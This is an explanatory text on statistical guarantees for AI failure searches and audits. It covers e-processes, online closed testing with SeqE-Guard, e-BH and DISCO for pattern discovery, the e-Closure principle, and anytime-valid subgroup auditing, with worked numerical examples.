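The bounds so far all start from a frozen list. But an automated search can run for weeks, and before it ends, a team may want to know how many real failures it has found. At that point nobody knows how long the list will be. New prompts may depend on the re-run results of earlier ones, and the team may stop whenever it likes, for example after the fiftieth finding.

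New hits can lower the bounds for hits already on the list. In the example with four hits, including D lowered the bound for the pair A and B from 2 to 1. If the search had found D a week after the others, and the team had already reported the bound of 2, it would have had to withdraw that claim.

Deciding when to stop based on the results raises the error rate even with a single prompt. Suppose θ is 10% and a prompt fails exactly 10% of the time, which makes it a false alarm. With 20 re-runs fixed in advance, the p-value falls to 0.05 or below 4.3% of the time. If the team instead checks the p-value after every re-run and stops once it reaches 0.05 or below, it wrongly confirms the prompt 9.1% of the time within the same 20 re-runs. With no limit on the number of re-runs, the p-value is certain to reach that level eventually.

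### Bets that allow stopping at any time

The remedy is to collect evidence as a running product of e-values, called an e-process:

$$M_n = E_1 \times E_2 \times \dots \times E_n.$$

Each factor must have an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything that happened before it. The earlier bet on a flagged prompt, which triples the gambler's money after each failure, meets this condition if the prompt fails at most 10% of the time, because then no round favours the gambler. The average of the product therefore stays at or below 1 after any number of rounds. This holds even if the gambler decides when to stop by looking at the results so far, because choosing when to stop can't give the gambler an advantage if none of the rounds do.

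An e-process also limits the chance of ever reaching a high value. Ville's inequality states that, under the null hypothesis,

$$P(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and leaves on reaching 20 dollars. The gambler leaves with at most one dollar on average, so the chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20.

With this bet, three failures in the first three re-runs turn the dollar into 27, so the team can stop there and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The bet loses some sensitivity, however. Five failures in 20 re-runs give a p-value of 0.043, but the bet ends with only about 5.6 dollars. To use the result as an e-value in a further calculation, the team has to take the amount held when it stopped, because the highest amount reached along the way isn't an e-value.

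### Counting real failures as they arrive

Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, extend closed testing to a stream of hypotheses that may never end. Their guarantee is

$$P\big(d(S) \le \text{number of real failures in } S, \text{ for all finite } S\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where S can contain any hits found so far or in the future. The bound for S uses only evidence that was available when the team tested the last hit in S, so later hits can't lower it. The 5% error allowance covers every claim the team will ever make about the stream.

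The main algorithm, SeqE-Guard, takes one e-value for each hit. Each e-value must be valid given everything that came before it, and fresh re-runs meet this condition if the model has no memory between conversations. The team finds a hit, re-runs its prompt, records the e-value, and lets the search use the results to write the next prompt. The team can also stop re-running a hit early if the evidence looks poor.

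The algorithm keeps a running product of the hits' e-values to compute a lower bound on the number of real failures among all hits so far. Whenever the product reaches 1/α, the algorithm raises the bound by one and permanently removes the largest e-value from the product. In Fischer and Ramdas's example, α = 0.05, so the product has to reach 20.

| Hit | E-value | Product before any removal | E-value removed | Bound for all hits so far |
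|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | None | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | None | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 22.4 | 14 | 2 |

At least two of the five hits are therefore real, although none has an e-value as high as 20. A Bonferroni-style test would require an e-value of at least 100 to confirm any one of them.

As with a fixed list, each group of hits is a candidate for the full set of false alarms, but the local test now rules it out if the running product of its e-values, taken in order, ever reaches 20. To certify two real failures, the algorithm has to rule out every candidate that contains at least four of the five hits. The first four hits are one such candidate. Their e-values multiply to 8, but the running product reached 20 at the second hit, so this candidate is ruled out. A test that used only the final product would keep it and certify one real failure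 instead of two.

The order of the hits therefore matters. If the same five e-values had arrived from smallest to largest, the bound would have been 1. The team has to keep the hits in the order it tested them.

To get a narrower set, the team decides whether to include each hit after seeing its e-value. The algorithm then multiplies the e-values in the set by any e-values below 1 from outside it, since a candidate that includes those weak hits is harder to rule out. In the example, the bound for hits 1, 2 and 5 is also 2, which is more informative than a bound of 2 for all five. The algorithm handles sets that grow in this way, while the full closed testing procedure also gives bounds for any other set but takes more computation.

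### Keeping false alarms from wiping out the evidence

Multiplying e-values works poorly when many hits are false alarms, because a single e-value of zero makes the product zero and the bound can never rise again. Fischer and Ramdas suggest hedging. If the team expects a share λ of hits to be real, it replaces each e-value E with 1 − λ + λE, which stays above zero as long as λ is below 1.

Suppose four false alarms, each with an e-value of zero, precede each real failure, which has an e-value of 83. Hedging with λ = 0.2 changes these e-values to 0.8 and 17.4. After 50 hits, the algorithm certifies that at least six of the ten strong hits are real. Without hedging, it would certify none. Averaging the e-values, the method for fixed lists with unknown dependence, would also certify none, because the mean of all 50 is only 16.6.

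The team must choose λ for each hit before testing it, but can use earlier hits to make the choice. The suggested default is roughly the share of earlier e-values that were above 1. A second improvement is to cap each e-value at the amount needed to raise the bound and scale up the smaller values to compensate. Any excess would be wasted, because the algorithm removes the largest e-value whenever the bound rises. In one example with a cap of 20, the smaller values are multiplied by about 3.5, or by 1.35 if the e-values are already hedged.

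Fischer and Ramdas tested these ideas at 90% confidence on simulated streams of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10%, 30% or 50% were real findings. Unhedged e-values gave very low bounds, hedging raised them substantially, and scaling raised them further. The hedged and scaled version did best when the evidence was strong, especially if real findings were rare, and during roughly the first 100 hypotheses of a stream. When the evidence was weaker, a closed testing version of an online formula by Katsevich and Ramdas did better. It certified roughly 10% to 20% more of the selected hypotheses than the original formula.

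Multiplication also requires the e-values to remain valid given the past, and they may not if the hits share an environment or a reference set. When the false alarms' e-values are exchangeable, as they can be with a shared reference set, a running average can replace the product. Under arbitrary dependence, a plain average doesn't work for a stream. If the first hit has an e-value of 30 and the second has zero, the average falls from 30 to 15, and the team would have to withdraw its claim about the first. Weights fixed in advance avoid this, but they require much larger e-values. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first hit needs an e-value of 40 to be confirmed, and the second needs 80.

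The theorem in the paper's title covers all online methods whose bounds are coherent, meaning that the bounds for two separate sets never add up to more than the bound for their union, and that adding one hit raises a bound by at most one. Any such method implies a test for each set, which rejects as soon as the set's bound rises above zero. Because the method never withdraws a bound, this test has to keep its error rate below 5% however long the stream runs. Earlier work had shown that running products with an average of 1 can reproduce or improve every such test. Even an online method that takes only p-values as input therefore relies on implicit bets, and making them explicit can reveal ways to improve the method.

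### Searching for patterns on a fixed budget

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind work on a related problem. They search for patterns in a model's behavior and test each one as a hypothesis with new queries. The search must stop when its query budget runs out, and nobody knows in advance how many patterns it will test. They control the false discovery rate instead of bounding the number of real failures.

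The final step is e-BH, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. With K hypotheses and an FDR target of α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα), and reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. For K = 30 and α = 10%, a hypothesis reported alone must have an e-value of at least 300, but if ten are reported, each needs only 30. The procedure is valid however the e-values depend on each other.

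K normally has to be fixed in advance. A team that allows for 30 hypotheses but tests only 12 must still use K = 30, so a single finding needs an e-value of 300 instead of 120. The team can't use the actual number because the search might stop opening new hypotheses after a false pattern gets a high e-value by chance. K would then be low when that e-value was high, and the FDR could exceed its target.

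Madras and colleagues developed DISCO, which restricts the search so that the actual number can be used. In each round, the search picks a hypothesis, sends a batch of queries to the model and converts the resulting p-value into an e-value, which multiplies the hypothesis's running total. One conversion formula turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5, so two such rounds give 25. DISCO freezes a hypothesis once its total reaches a set limit or it has used its allotted rounds. The choice of what to test next may depend only on the broad range each total falls in, not on the model's answers. In the experiments, the agent making this choice started each round with a cleared context, and a separate agent wrote the queries.

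The restrictions make the number of hypotheses independent of a false pattern's exact e-value, given the ranges the search has seen. The FDR is then at most

$$\alpha\,E_A + \bar K\,P_H,$$

where K̄ is the maximum number of hypotheses, P_H is the probability that a false pattern reaches the limit, and E_A is the largest average e-value of a false pattern that has stayed below it, over the possible numbers of rounds. The settings matter a great deal. With a target of 5% and at most 30 hypotheses, the limit on the FDR is about 12% for one typical choice and 5.2% for another. If it is too high, the team can run e-BH with a stricter target to compensate.

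### Five tasks and a replication check

The researchers used Gemini, GPT and Claude models to search for patterns in five tasks. The two text tasks were to find when a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English and when it answers without hedging. The three image tasks were to find when a model favours cats of a certain colour, when it favours right-handed people, and when it correctly reflects a pattern across a vertical axis.

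No list of the true patterns exists, so the researchers re-tested every reported pattern with 100 new queries and counted a pattern as verified if its new p-value was at most 0.05. They estimated the FDR mainly from the share of large p-values, since false patterns should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Heuristic searches that rely on a model's own judgement report many false patterns. Adding e-BH largely fixes this but loses about a third of their true discoveries on average. Individual results vary widely around the averages. In the recipe task, a search that kept refining its queries had an estimated FDR of 83% when a Gemini model ran it and 8% when a Claude model did.

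DISCO more than made up for the loss. The table compares it with an "investigator" agent that keeps a research log and with a version of e-BH that also adapts its queries but fixes K in advance. The counts are averages per run.

| Method | Text: verified patterns | Text: estimated FDR | Images: verified patterns | Images: estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
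| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive e-BH, K fixed | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | under 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | under 1% | 6.9 | 1% |

The reflection task was an exception. DISCO verified about one pattern per run, while the investigator agent without e-BH verified 2.25 but had an estimated FDR of 41%. Some heuristic searches exceeded the target FDR even with e-BH. One that simply asked the model about its own behavior had an estimated FDR of 29% in the handedness task. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of its hypotheses were too vaguely stated to test properly.

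The version of DISCO in these experiments guarantees the FDR limit if no false pattern reaches the freezing limit, which the researchers expect to be true about 97% of the time on average.

### What an FDR limit means for a single run

Suppose a search with an FDR limit of 10% reports 50 findings. It is tempting to conclude that about 45 are real, but the limit applies to the average over many runs. For a single run, Markov's inequality gives

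$$P(\text{FDP} \ge 0.5) \le \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.2.$$

Before the run, the team knows only that there is at most a 20% chance that half or more of its findings will be false. The chance that all of them are false could be as high as 10%, so the team can't claim even one real finding with 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that more than half are real, it would need an FDR limit of 2.5%.

The reverse inference, from a simultaneous bound to the FDR, works much better. If a team reports only sets for which a simultaneous bound certifies, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the hits are false alarms, its FDR is at most 0.95 × 5% + 5%, or 9.75%.

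Closed testing and e-BH give different guarantees from the same evidence. Suppose a team tests 30 hypotheses, and ten have e-values of 40 while the rest have e-values of zero. At a 10% FDR target, e-BH reports all ten. Closed testing with averaged e-values certifies, with 90% confidence, that at least four of the ten are real. If the ten e-values were 80, this bound would rise to eight, but e-BH would still report the same ten with the same FDR limit.

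An FDR limit may be enough for a long exploratory search whose findings will all be re-tested, and it usually allows more findings. But a published count of real failures needs the simultaneous bound. Madras and colleagues don't provide one, and the related work they review doesn't include one for AI evaluations.

### One principle behind both guarantees

Xu and colleagues showed that FDR control and simultaneous bounds follow from a single rule, the e-Closure Principle. It starts, like closed testing, by treating every group K as a candidate for the full set of false alarms, and gives each candidate an e-value e_K. The team may report a set R if

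$$\frac{|R \cap K|}{|R|} \le \alpha\,e_K \quad \text{for every } K.$$

The left side is the FDP that R would have if K were the true set of false alarms. The true set T is one of the candidates, so the actual FDP is at most α·e_T. Since e_T averages at most 1, the FDR is at most α.

Every method that controls the FDR is a case of e-Closure. Given such a method, we can define e_K as the FDP that its reported set would have under K, divided by α. Because the method controls the FDR, e_T has an average of at most 1, and the method satisfies the rule. Similarly, every valid simultaneous bound is a case of closed testing or can be improved to one.

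Ordinary closed testing needs less information from the same e-values. It rules out a candidate when e_K reaches 1/α and otherwise keeps it. If e_T is below 1/α, the true set is kept and all the bounds d(S) are correct. Because the same number, e_T, limits both kinds of error, the team can see the results before choosing which guarantee to report. In the example with 30 hypotheses, the team could report the ten findings with an FDR limit of 10%, or report with 90% confidence that at least four of them are real.

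The principle has improved several standard methods. Xu and colleagues applied it to the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg for arbitrary dependence, and raised its discoveries from 129 to 145 in a data set with 4,289 hypotheses. They left improving Benjamini–Hochberg as an open problem, which Goeman (2026) solved in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*. His version never makes fewer discoveries than the original and is valid under the same positive dependence. In the same data set, it made 801 discoveries instead of 767, again with a 5% target. Both improvements are for lists of fixed length, so a team could use them after a search but not to update its claims during one.

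### Auditing for any weak spot

Sometimes a team wants to know only whether a model has a serious weak spot, and can afford a few dozen human labels at most. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. The null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy reaches a required level in every subgroup that makes up at least, say, 5% of its inputs. The auditor may switch subgroups at any time, because a bet against any such subgroup is unfavourable under this hypothesis.

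Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that it is only 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.17, or about 2.35, and each correct one by 0.60/0.83, or about 0.72. In a subgroup where accuracy really is 60%, the money typically reaches 20 dollars after about 20 answers. The auditor can then conclude that at least one weak subgroup exists, but not which one or how many. The number of weak subgroups isn't well defined, because the inputs can be divided in many overlapping ways.

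To decide whether a model passes, the researchers test the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a weak subgroup within a budget of m answers. Rejecting this claim means that the model has passed this particular audit. They prove that no valid test can reject it before the m-th answer with a probability above the test's error rate. At most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, so the researchers can test both at the 5% level without dividing the error allowance between them.

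One experiment simulated a model with reduced accuracy on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An auditor given the location of the weakness needed only about 15 to 25 answers to detect it. Auditors that learned from earlier answers took longer than this, but did much better than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. The most sensitive version of the test adjusted the accuracy it bet on and allowed for a learning period before the auditor found the weak subgroup.

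The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With the required accuracy set at 83%, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weaker categories, although it had no category labels for the cases.

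Passing such an audit means little if the auditor is weak. In the GPQA experiment, the auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a weak spot. The test still worked correctly, because those auditors had not found the weak spot. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass supports a claim about the whole model only if the auditor would eventually find any weak subgroup that exists, and only as the budget grows without limit.
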